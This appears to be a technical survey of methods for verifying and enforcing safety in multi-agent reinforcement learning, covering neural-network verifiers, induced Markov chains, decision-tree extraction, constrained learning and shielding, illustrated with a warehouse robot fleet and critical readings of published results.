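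In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) present a verifier that first tries bound propagation, which is fast. If the result is undecided, the verifier uses the bounds to fix as many ReLUs as possible as active or inactive, then passes the remaining problem to an exact mixed-integer solver. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander, checking whether the craft's tilt stayed within a limit at a given step. For the first two steps, bounds alone were enough and took about a tenth of a second. From the fourth step on, every case needed the exact solver, and the tenth step took between 396 and 553 seconds. An earlier exact method took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the tenth step, and an older tool exceeded the 10,000-second limit from the sixth step on.

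Checking requirements without a time limit is undecidable in general for these systems, but some have a short proof in the form of an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever. For a policy that balances a pole on a cart, Hosseini and colleagues proved in under 12 seconds that the pole stays up indefinitely. For another policy, the verifier timed out on two of the four angle limits they tried. Both results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics, because the solver cannot handle the trigonometric functions in the original.

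### Why memory makes it harder

Many MARL policies use recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from one step to the next. A verifier treats this state as an additional input, and its possible values depend on everything the agent may have observed before.

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small recurrent network. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output z that feeds back into the next step, starting from zero:

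zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), where y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Interval bounds place y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ could be as high as 1 at every step. The upper bound on z therefore rises from 1 to 2 to 3 over three steps. But y₁ can never exceed y₂, because x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂, so z stays at zero. Interval bounds can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps but not after three, while the exact method proves it in both cases.

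With several agents, the verifier also has to track how the agents' hidden states relate to each other. For the two robots that take turns at a contested cell, bounds that give each hidden state its own range fail, just as separate checks do. Exact constraints on the joint system keep the two states linked, but they make the solver's problem larger.

Marzari and colleagues propose a definition of a violation that counts only feasible hidden states, meaning those that a real history can produce. They point out that standard abstractions also admit infeasible states, so a verifier that uses them may report failures that never happen. Transformers raise a further problem because they process a history through attention instead of a hidden state, and attention is not piecewise linear. Most exact methods work only on piecewise linear networks.

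Hosseini and colleagues also verified recurrent teams in Simple Spread, a task in which agents must cover landmarks without colliding. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. They had to use the exact solver in every case, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. Neither requirement covers collisions, so the results do not show whether the agents avoid each other.

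### Building the Markov chain a policy induces

All of these methods analyse the inside of a network because their inputs range over continuous intervals. On a grid with finitely many states, a tool can instead compute the network's action in each one. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this by connecting reinforcement learning to the probabilistic model checker Storm. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the policy for an action, adds only the states that can follow that action, and repeats this for each new state. When no new states appear, the result is a discrete-time Markov chain that behaves exactly as the policy does in the modelled environment. Storm can then compute the probability of any event expressible in PCTL.

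The chain omits every action the policy never takes, so it can be far smaller than the full model. Two papers apply the tool to single policies, *COOL-MC* (2026) for maintaining a network of bridges and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) for treating sepsis. The sepsis model is small enough to check in full. The sepsis paper notes that this becomes intractable for larger environments, though the policy's own chain may still be small enough to check.

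*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extended the method to teams whose members act one after another. The state records whose turn it is, and a wrapper passes each query to that agent's network, so the team can be checked as a single policy. In one experiment, three agents collected coins on a 4×4 grid in a game that ended if two of them collided. The chain had only 199 states, and it took 47 seconds to establish that the trained agents collide with a probability of 36%, which their average rewards did not reveal. Gross was not trying to train good agents, so this figure is weak evidence of what learned teams can achieve.

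The chain can be much smaller than the full model. In a simple betting game, the full model had about 100 million states with 23 agents and exceeded the available memory with 24, while the chain for 100 trained agents had 100 states. Near the end of a battle between two Pokémon, with little health left and one healing item, the chain had 6,720 states and the full model had over 31 million. For a complete battle, the method did not finish within 24 hours.

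Three assumptions stand between this method and the warehouse:

- **Turns.** The robots move simultaneously, so the tool would have to query all four networks before each transition. A model in which they take turns cannot contain the case where two robots enter an empty cell at the same moment.
- **Fixed choices.** If a policy chooses at random, Gross's tool uses only its most likely action. A robot that waits in 98% of encounters and enters in 2% would appear as one that always waits, and the computed collision probability could be zero. Including every action would repair this, but then the chain branches over all combinations of the agents' choices.
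- **Full observation.** Gross's agents see the whole state. Gross calls an extension to partial observations straightforward, and for policies without memory it is. With recurrent policies, the chain's states must include the hidden states, whose real-valued entries may never repeat exactly. If each step has two possible outcomes and no two histories lead to the same state, the chain for a 500-step shift has about 10¹⁵⁰ states.

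Using the real networks in the model removes one source of mismatch with the warehouse, but the engineer still has to justify the model's probabilities for new orders, slipping wheels and sensor faults.

### What agents could achieve, and swarms of any size

Before the 2025 work on recurrent teams, Lomuscio and others had studied agents in which a neural network perceives the environment and conventional code chooses the action. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, verified such agents against a strategic logic, a language for statements about what a group of agents can bring about. The formula

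⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe

means that the agent *own* has a strategy that leads to a safe state after k steps, whatever the others do. LTL has no such operator, because it describes runs and not the choices behind them.

Their example has two aircraft on a dangerous course. Each carries networks that issue a climb or descent advisory every second, and the pilot chooses among accelerations that comply with it. The formula is true if one pilot can secure more than 100 feet of vertical separation after k seconds. This means that a suitable sequence of choices exists, but a trained policy or a real pilot might not make those choices. The formula also concerns only the state after k seconds, so it can be true even if the aircraft are too close before then.

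Running times were hard to predict. When the aircraft started about 50 feet apart vertically, the fastest version of the method checked five seconds of flight in under ten seconds. When they started about 10 feet apart, no version could check four seconds of flight within an hour. Akintunde and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so some cases will remain difficult for any tool. They also gave an exponential-time nondeterministic procedure for finding violations.

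All of these results hold for a fixed number of agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) removes this restriction for swarms of identical agents. The proof replaces all but a few agents with one abstract "zero-one" agent, which records whether each possible state has at least one agent in it, but not how many. This loses nothing essential because, in their model, an agent's next state may depend on which actions the others perform, but not on which agents perform them or how many do.

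Suppose the requirement is that any two agents stay alive in every possible course of events. The engineer checks it once for two ordinary agents alone and once for two ordinary agents together with the zero-one agent. The requirement holds for every swarm of two or more agents if and only if both checks succeed.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a colony needs guards. Guarding reduces an agent's health, resting restores it, and everyone loses health if nobody guards. A network trained by deep Q-learning determines whether an agent volunteers, but a volunteer may still rest. The verifier showed that two agents can survive for three to five steps only if the colony has at least three members. The stronger requirement, that two agents survive whatever happens, failed after one step because all the volunteers might rest at once.

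The restriction on counting matters for a warehouse because one robot entering a cell produces the same set of actions as two robots entering it together. The model's rules therefore cannot specify that robots are blocked or damaged when two enter at once. An engineer could still ask whether two particular robots ever occupy the same cell, but the model would not correctly describe what happens afterwards.

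### Games with neural perception

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), from a group that includes Marta Kwiatkowska and David Parker, adds probability to agents of this kind. It covers two agents with opposed goals that act at the same time in a continuous environment. Each agent's network sorts what it observes into finitely many categories. The algorithm divides the environment's infinitely many states into a finite number of regions, within which these categories and the rewards stay constant. It then repeatedly calculates, for each region, the best reward one agent can secure against the other's worst response. The results converge to the true value of the game.

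In their example, two vehicles compete for parking spots in a square area, and the network maps each position to one of 16 grid points. The algorithm computes the agents' strategies, so the agents do not learn how to act. The method can therefore construct agents with guarantees, but it does not verify policies that are already trained. Treating a teammate as an opponent also makes the guarantee pessimistic for a cooperative fleet, though it would still hold however that teammate was retrained.

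Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) allow agents' goals to differ without being opposed, and look for equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. They show that solving the game exactly from the last step backwards can select arbitrarily bad equilibria, and propose an approximate method instead. In *HSVI-based online minimax strategies for partially observable stochastic games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024) give one agent a partial view through a neural network but let the other know the full state, whereas every robot in a decentralised fleet has a partial view.

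### How large the verified teams are

The experiments with learned components in teams differ in what they prove, but their sizes give an idea of what is currently feasible.

| Work | Agents | Neural networks | Longest completed analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | 2 aircraft | 9 per aircraft, each with 7 layers of 45 units | 5 steps, for some starting positions |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | any number, all identical | 1 shared, with 2 layers of 4 units | 5 steps |
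| Hosseini and colleagues | 2 and 4 | recurrent, with 2 layers of 8 units | time bounds of up to 9 steps |
| Gross | 3 in the coin game, 100 in the betting game | 2 layers of 256 units | no time limit |

Gross's networks are the widest, and the analysis has no limit on the number of steps, because the tool only queries the networks without analyzing their ReLUs. But it needs a finite model and, in its current form, agents that take turns and see everything. Hosseini and colleagues allow simultaneous moves, partial views and memory, which is much closer to the warehouse fleet, but their longest time bound is 9 steps and a shift lasts 500. An inductive invariant could in principle cover the whole shift, but so far they have reported one only for a single agent balancing a pole.

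## Can a simpler model be verified in place of the trained team?

An engineer can check much longer runs by replacing the networks with a model small enough for a model checker, but the proof then applies to the replacement. If the replacement uses interval bounds, a "safe" result also holds for the network. Decision trees and Markov chains of risk levels only resemble the trained system, so the engineer has to find out whether they are more or less safe than the original.

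### Turning a network into a tree

A decision tree picks an action through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the nearest robot is less than two cells away. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, and the leaves divide the possible inputs into boxes with one action each. This makes a tree much easier to analyse than a neural network.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the method from which later work on tree extraction descends. VIPER trains a tree to imitate a network, then runs the system under the tree's control. For every state the system reaches, it records the action the network would have chosen, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree.

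The weighting matters because a policy's agreement with the network is a poor measure of its quality. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy deviates from the expert in a single state per run and receives no reward, while another deviates in almost every state and receives nearly the maximum reward.

Bastani and colleagues also found a flaw in a tree that its network did not share. In a simplified game of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but they used a solver to find that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. They added one node to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. A tree could also be correct where its network is wrong. Neither case is a problem for them, because they use the tree as the controller and discard the network.

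*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams. In one of its games, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is real. When the researchers extracted each defender's tree separately, both trees relied mostly on the position of the real target. MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time, and takes into account what the teammates' finished trees will probably do. Its defenders succeeded 44 percentage points more often against a range of opponents. Milani and colleagues also intend the trees to replace the networks, but they measured only performance and proved nothing about safety.

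### From drones to PRISM

Farooq and Iqbal built a complete verification procedure on tree extraction. Their drones search a 20×20 grid for three targets in episodes of up to 200 steps, and exchange messages with others within eight cells. The procedure has four stages:

1. Features. The researchers convert each drone's observations and messages into 50 quantities, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the raw observations matched the networks in 78.2% of decisions, and the added features raised this to 97.9%.
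2. Trees. A standard algorithm, CART, grows one tree per drone from 100,000 recorded decisions. Each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes. The figure of 97.9% comes from 20,000 further decisions and applies to teams of five. For seven drones it is 96.8%.
3. Translation. A program rewrites the trees as a PRISM model that uses only whole numbers. A test for a distance of at most 3.5, for example, becomes a test for a squared distance of at most 12. The model also allows for imperfect leaves: it takes a leaf's action with a probability equal to that leaf's accuracy, and otherwise a random different action.
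4. Model checking. PRISM computes the probabilities of 18 properties written in PCTL. For collisions, it examines two drones at a time.

CART counts every disagreement equally, whereas VIPER gives more weight to those that hurt performance more. Farooq and Iqbal also grow the trees separately, which made the defenders lose their coordination when it was done in the MAVIPER experiments.

### Adding up the pairs

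The collision check relies on the union bound:

Pr(any collision) ≤ Σ Pr(drones i and j collide)

The sum runs over all pairs and doesn't require the collisions to be independent. An episode in which two pairs collide counts once on the left and twice on the right, so the sum can be too high but never too low.

Among seven drones, the collision probabilities of the 21 pairs range from 0.008% to 0.042% and add up to 0.41%, compared with 0.38% in simulation. For three drones, the pairs give 0.12%, compared with 0.10% from checking the whole team directly. But the sum grows roughly with the square of the team size. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that ten drones, with 45 pairs at about 0.03% each, would reach 1.35%, which exceeds their 1% limit even though no pair is unusually dangerous.

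The inequality is sound only if the pair probabilities are correct, and here they are estimates. The two drones in a pair react to the positions and messages of the other five, so a model of the pair has to represent those five too. Farooq and Iqbal replace the other five with random processes. They distinguish 48 coarse situations by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance, and use 1,000 recorded runs to estimate how a drone moves in each. Four of the 48 situations never occurred in these runs.

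With five drones, the trees met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five concerning safety. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six of the results:

| Property, five drones | Required | Trees in PRISM | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
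| Drones always keep their minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team captures all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Team makes a coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The other failure was a requirement that the drones take on different roles, which held with a probability of 68.8% instead of 75%.

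The count of 16 may be one too high. One of the properties counted as met requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70%. There are only three targets, and all properties apply to the same 200 steps, so this appears to be the same event as capturing all targets, which has a probability of 43.8%. Unless the two definitions differ in a way the formulas do not show, the team failed three properties. This does not affect the safety results.

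### Does the result carry over to the networks?

With 97.9% agreement per decision, a drone's tree would match its network for all 200 steps of an episode only about 1.4% of the time (0.979²⁰⁰) if disagreements were independent. On average, the tree would make about four moves per episode that the network would not have made.

Most such moves are harmless, but a worst-case guarantee has to assume that any of them could cause a collision. Under this assumption, Farooq and Iqbal show that the networks' collision probability is at most the trees' collision probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. That product alone is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless, as they acknowledge. If the trees' collision probability were 0.3%, keeping the networks' bound below 1% would require even a single tree to match its network in 99.9965% of decisions.

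About 68% of the disagreements arise in crowded areas and only 7% within two cells of another drone. That smaller share still amounts to roughly 1.5 disagreements per full-length episode for a five-drone team. It also doesn't measure how accurate the trees are at close range, which depends on how often the drones are that close together. If they spent only 2% of their time at that distance, the trees would be wrong in about 7% of those decisions, more than three times the average rate.

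The estimated neighbours are a second source of error. Farooq and Iqbal assume an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, which gives a worst case of 1.68 points across 21 pairs. Adding this to 0.41% gives a total of 2.09%, which they wrongly describe as "well below the 1% safety threshold".

The calculation may be too pessimistic. The 0.08 points are the change in the collision property when the researchers halved the calibration data, and they define that property for the whole team. If the figure already covers all the pairs, multiplying it by 21 is a mistake, and the total would be only 0.49%. An error of 0.08 points per pair would be at least about twice as large as any of the pair probabilities. Whether the figure applies to one pair or the whole team, a change observed in one test is not an upper bound on the error.

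Farooq and Iqbal support their bounds with simulations of the original networks, and do not claim that the bounds are provably conservative. The networks' safety figures in these simulations differ from those of the trees by at most 0.6 points. They describe the differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but each difference in their table is larger than the stated margin (for separation, 0.6 against 0.29), so the trees and networks behave measurably differently. The networks did better in all six comparisons, which is reassuring for these policies but doesn't guarantee the same for other policies.

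For seven drones, the comparison is less informative than the closeness of 0.41% and 0.38% suggests. If that simulation also ran for 10,000 episodes, its sampling error is about 0.12 percentage points, so the true rate could well be above the supposed upper bound.

Even without the trees, the simulations are good evidence that the networks collide in well under 1% of episodes from random starting positions. The trees would be most valuable for failures too rare to appear in simulation, but for those failures the simulations cannot confirm that the trees' results also hold for the networks.

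### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is to control the drones with the trees instead of the networks. Disagreement between the two would then no longer matter for safety. Judging by the table, performance would drop modestly, by about four points on the two capture tasks with the largest differences. The estimated neighbours would remain a problem. Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing each estimated probability with a confidence interval and having PRISM use the worst value in it. They expect this to raise the five-drone collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still within the limit, but they have not yet done it.

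Even a tree that serves as the controller is hard to verify over a long run. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart, but only for ten steps and with simplified physics. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined three VIPER trees and three trees trained by another method on a similar task. All six had nearly perfect average returns and were verified for ten steps, but none could be verified for 200. One VIPER tree actually failed from 12 of 100 million random starting positions, and ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed these failures.

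König and colleagues also used the verifier's counterexamples to repair trees. They traced each predicted failure back to earlier states and resumed training from there. On the cart, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The second figure is a minimum because the verifier ran out of memory in most runs. On the simpler task of driving a car out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof for the full 200 steps. Both tasks have a single agent and known, deterministic physics.

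Another approach measures the gap between model and reality. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, train a small finite model of an unknown environment together with a simplified policy that can run in both. They then run the policy in the real environment and measure how well the model predicts each next state. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured prediction error is within ε of its true value after

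T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps, or about 22,000 steps for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. This leads to a bound on the average difference between model and environment in the discounted probability of an event such as a collision.

The bound multiplies the prediction error by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for a discount factor of 0.99, so a guarantee to within one percentage point requires a prediction error of at most about 0.0001. The measured error also includes the environment's own randomness, so even a perfect model of a coin toss would have an error of 0.5. The bound would therefore be very loose for a warehouse with unpredictable orders. The method covers only one agent, but it expresses the mismatch as a number that an engineer can estimate.

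### A Markov chain of risk levels

Dong and colleagues leave the policy out of the model altogether. Their chain, which they estimate from a robot's sampled runs, has five states: negligible risk, three levels of increasing risk, and a crash. If the runs contain nᵢⱼ moves from level i to level j, the estimated probability of that move is

pᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ₁ + nᵢ₂ + … + nᵢ₅)

A second, two-state chain ends the mission at each step with a fixed probability, chosen to give the right average length. PRISM combines the two chains and computes the following properties, where a critical situation means the highest risk level short of a crash:

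| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Safety | probability that the mission ends without a crash |
| Robustness | probability of reaching a critical situation and then finishing without a crash, divided by the probability of reaching one |
| Resilience | 1 minus the expected total deviation from negligible risk in a successful mission, as a share of the worst possible total |
| Detection | 1 minus the expected number of steps to the first critical situation, as a share of the expected length of a safe mission |
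| Recovery | expected number of steps from the first critical situation back to negligible risk |

Suppose a safe mission lasts 100 steps and the three risk levels count as deviations of 1, 2 and 3. A robot that spends 20 steps at the first level and 5 at the third accumulates 35 points out of a possible 300, so its resilience is about 0.88. If it first becomes critical after 40 steps, its detection score is 0.6. Dong and colleagues could not compute recovery because PRISM and Storm do not support the nested formula it requires.

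Over the first 300 training episodes, safety and robustness stayed high, while resilience and detection did not improve. The abstract's conclusion that standard training "cannot improve dependability properties" is too broad for a study of one learning algorithm, one robot and one reward function. Safety had little room to improve because the robot moved cautiously from the start. A mission also counts as safe if it ends without a crash, even if the robot got stuck on the way, so this property has the same weakness as the parked fleet's perfect record.

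Training won't necessarily raise every score either. A robot that gets into critical situations sooner has a higher detection score. When the researchers increased sensor noise, safety and robustness fell, but detection and resilience rose. They explain the rise in resilience partly by its definition, which excludes missions that end in a crash, so with more noise the worst missions drop out of the average.

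The chain also does not record how the robot arrived at its current risk level. Suppose a robot always passes through medium risk to high risk, then turns around and leaves through medium risk. Half of the recorded moves out of medium risk lead to high risk and half lead away from it. The chain therefore gives a robot approaching through medium risk a 50% chance of moving to high risk next, when the real robot always does. More data would not correct this error, because the model would need extra states that distinguish approaching from leaving.

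### Moves that no run contained

If the sampled runs contain no move from level i to a crash, then nᵢⱼ is zero and so is the estimated probability. PRISM treats that estimate as the true probability. In the three-state chain for the warehouse, robots that are *close* collide with a probability of 0.0001 per step. An engineer who records 1,000 *close* steps, or about 18 shifts, has a 90% chance of seeing no collision. The resulting chain then has no path to *collision*, and PRISM computes the probability of a collision-free shift as exactly 1. Even with 300 shifts of data, the chance of seeing no collision is almost one in five.

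A common remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant β to every count. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that the resulting estimates are the best predictions on average if the true probabilities come from a particular distribution, which β determines. Choosing β therefore means making an assumption about the probabilities before seeing any data. When failures are rare, that assumption can determine whether the model meets a requirement. After 1,000 *close* steps without a collision, β = 1 gives a collision probability of about 0.001 per step and a probability of about 0.95 that a shift is collision-free, which fails the 99% requirement. With β = 0.1, the same data give 0.0001 and 0.9945, which meets it. Farooq and Iqbal also apply smoothing to situations that their recorded drones rarely or never encountered.

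A confidence bound avoids this arbitrary choice by giving the largest probability still compatible with the sample. Dong and colleagues cite a method for calculating such bounds for Markov chains. Marzari and colleagues list the probabilities of rare events over long horizons among the open problems for verifying learned policies in general.

### What a team version would need

For a fleet, the engineer would first have to define the risk levels. Distance alone works poorly in a warehouse, where robots routinely pass each other in neighbouring aisles, so the levels would also have to reflect the robots' headings. They would have to include failures without a crash, such as two robots blocking each other for the rest of the shift. Successful completion should require deliveries, so that a stuck fleet does not count as dependable.

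The next decision is how much of the team to include in each state. Four robots form six pairs, and if each pair can be at any of four levels short of a crash, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, although some are geometrically impossible. Three hundred shifts provide 150,000 moves, or about 37 per combination on average, but most would fall into a few common combinations, leaving few or none for the dangerous ones. Recording only the closest pair requires just five levels, including a crash, so each level has far more data on average. But the chain then cannot distinguish one close encounter from three at once, or show which robots were involved.

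The runs must come from the whole fleet working together, because a robot tested alone never meets another. They also need the right mix of ordinary and rush shifts, since the counts combine both. If the operator retrains one robot, the counts for all four become outdated.

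## Can safety requirements be enforced while the agents are still learning?

Checking a policy after training can't prevent damage the agents cause while learning, and if the policy fails, the engineer has to train another. Several methods therefore build safety requirements into training. Constrained learning aims to keep violations below a limit on average. Assured multi-agent reinforcement learning lets the agents learn only within a plan that meets probabilistic requirements in an abstract model. A shield blocks every joint action that could lead to a violation, provided its model of the environment is correct.

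### Penalties and cost limits

The usual way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one and raise the penalty until collisions become rare. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj et al., 2021) tested this with pairs of agents crossing four small grid maps. With independent Q-learning, where each agent learns as if it were alone, raising the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions. On two maps, high penalties made the agents stop trying to reach their targets. CQ-learning, which takes the other agent into account where conflicts arise, led to far fewer collisions but did not eliminate them.

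Constrained learning separates safety from reward. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give each agent i a cost Cᵢ and a limit dᵢ, and look for the joint policy with the highest reward that satisfies

E [ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ

The left side is the expected total cost over a run, with later costs discounted by γ. Suppose the warehouse's designers assign a cost of 1 to each collision, leave out the discounting and set the limit at 0.01 per shift. A fleet that averages one collision per hundred shifts meets this limit exactly. The limit is at least as strict as the PCTL requirement of a 99% chance of a collision-free shift, but it still permits individual collisions.

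The limit also gives the learner a reason to accept more collisions, up to the allowed average. The slow policy collides in 0.5% of shifts and the fast one in 4%. A fleet that uses the fast policy in one shift out of seven and the slow one otherwise averages exactly the allowed 0.01 collisions per shift and delivers more than it would with the slow policy alone. Discounting makes the limit much weaker. If γ is 0.99, a collision at step 400 counts as only 0.018, so the fleet could have one at that step in 55% of its shifts and still comply.

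Gu and colleagues propose two algorithms. One, MACPO, updates the agents' policies one after another. Each agent looks for the policy change that most improves the team's estimated reward while keeping its own estimated cost within the limit. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the estimates come from data collected under the old policies. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of MACPO never lowers the reward and satisfies every limit at every iteration.

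The practical version of MACPO has a weaker guarantee. The proof uses the largest difference between the old and new policies in any state. This is intractable to compute, so the practical version averages the difference over sampled states. It also approximates reward and cost with linear functions. Because of these approximations, an update can exceed a cost limit, and the algorithm then takes a step that only reduces cost. Guaranteeing safety at every iteration also requires a safe starting policy, but the experiments started with unsafe ones.

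The other algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, maximises

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and raises the multiplier λ while the cost is above the limit. This amounts to a penalty that adjusts itself. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method does not guarantee hard safety constraints.

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots in which different agents control different limbs. Costs fell to zero or nearly zero on every task, while methods without constraints kept entering unsafe areas. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses a harder test, in which three agents push one package around obstacles. A single cost for touching an obstacle does not show which agent should have acted differently, and assigning every agent the same cost can leave them deadlocked.

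SafeDiSTL divides the cost according to each agent's influence. It assigns each run a margin, such as the smallest distance between package and obstacle, using signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for continuous quantities. A negative margin measures how far they overlapped. Whenever the overlap exceeds its previous maximum in the episode, the method divides the increase among the agents in proportion to how strongly each agent's current action affects the margin. It calculates this influence by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion.

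With one obstacle, six training runs per method and 500 test episodes per run, the average results were:

| Method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

SafeDiSTL did much better than the others, but still violated the constraint in almost one episode in five. With three obstacles, only 17.4% of its episodes were free of contact, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO failed here despite its near-zero costs on the earlier benchmark, so a low cost on one task implies little about another. Even on a single task, low costs may not last. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that small disturbances to some agents' observations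 can raise the safety costs of policies trained with either of Gu's algorithms while the reward stays normal.

### Learning inside a verified plan

Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, use a model checker before the agents start learning. In their example, two robots patrol a nuclear plant with six rooms, one of them heavily irradiated. The robots have to satisfy three constraints:

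| Constraint | In PCTL |
|---|---|
| The robots visit every room three times with a probability of at least 0.80 | P≥0.80 [F finished] |
| The battery level does not drop below 0.35 | R≥0.35 [F finished] |
| The accumulated risk of radiation damage is at most 0.20 | R≤0.20 [F finished] |

The operator R is the expected total of a quantity, here battery charge or risk, by the end of the patrol. The risk depends on which hallway the robots use to enter and leave the irradiated room. Using hallway A takes about 30 seconds and carries a risk of 0.03, while using hallway D takes 46 seconds and carries a risk of 0.07. Three visits through D would bring the total risk to 0.21, which exceeds the limit, while three through A would bring it to only 0.09.

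The engineer first builds an abstract Markov decision process, a model that lists the available actions in each state and their consequences. It records which room each robot is in, how often the robots have visited each room, and the battery use and risk of every move. It leaves out positions within rooms and the details of travel, and assumes the longest distance between two rooms when calculating battery use. PRISM then searches this model for a policy that meets the constraints while using little battery and taking little risk. The resulting policy made each robot solely responsible for two rooms and had them share two others.

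The robots then trained with Q-learning in a more realistic simulator, but could choose only actions that fitted this plan. Over 200 training episodes, they never exceeded the risk limit, and they kept enough battery from very early on. Robots without the plan needed more than 150 episodes to complete the patrol consistently, and until then they often ran down a battery or accumulated too much risk. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk, 9%, but broke the battery constraint. The plan made learning faster and safer, but did not lead to the lowest risk.

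Riley and colleagues warn that the guarantees apply to the abstract model and may not hold if it fails to capture the problem. For example, each step of the PRISM model moves a single robot from room to room, so the model includes no encounters in a hallway. If one robot blocked the way out of the irradiated room, the other would stay longer than 30 seconds and face more risk than the model accounts for. A warehouse operator would need a much more detailed model, because collisions depend on the movements that this one omits.

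The method later covered larger teams. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, describes a patrol by two light robots and a heavier one with better radiation protection, so the plan can assign the more dangerous rooms to the heavier robot. Riley states that the constraints assure neither safety nor task completion if the engineer's prior knowledge is inaccurate.

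### Blocking moves that lose a safety game

A verified plan fixes much of the agents' behaviour in advance and accepts a calculated amount of risk, whereas a shield intervenes only to prevent a violation. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adapted the idea from single agents to teams. For the specification G ¬collision, which means that no collision ever occurs, they would construct a shield as follows:

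1. Translate the specification into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step. This one needs only two states: *no collision so far* and *collision*, which it can never leave.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton. It can be coarse. For two agents in a corridor, the distance between them is enough.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round, the environment determines what the shield observes, and the team answers with a joint action. The team loses if it ever reaches *collision*.
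4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the team can avoid losing forever. Start with all collision-free states. Remove every state in which some observation leaves the team without a joint action that stays inside the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. In operation, let a joint action through if it keeps the game in the winning region. Otherwise replace it with one that does, and change as few agents' actions as possible.

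In the warehouse, the two robots face each other across one empty cell, and both choose to drive forward. The shield rejects (forward, forward) because it leads to *collision*. Both (forward, wait) and (wait, forward) are safe and change only one robot's action, so the designers need a rule for choosing between them. If robot 1 has priority, the shield sends (forward, wait) instead, and robot 2 receives a small penalty during training for the blocked move. The robots now stand head-on, and neither can get past until one of them turns round. The shield does not force either robot to turn, because the specification does not require progress.

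Looking one step ahead is enough here because the robots can stop at once. Suppose instead that a moving robot rolls one more cell after braking. If two robots are driving towards each other with one empty cell between them, a collision is already unavoidable, so the winning region excludes that state. The shield must make at least one robot brake when three empty cells are left. Solving the whole game finds states like this, where a collision can no longer be avoided, automatically.

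A shield can also remove unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses, which Adalat and colleagues call masking. The agent then always carries out the action it chose, whereas if the shield replaces unsafe actions after the choice, the agent may experience the result of an action it did not choose.

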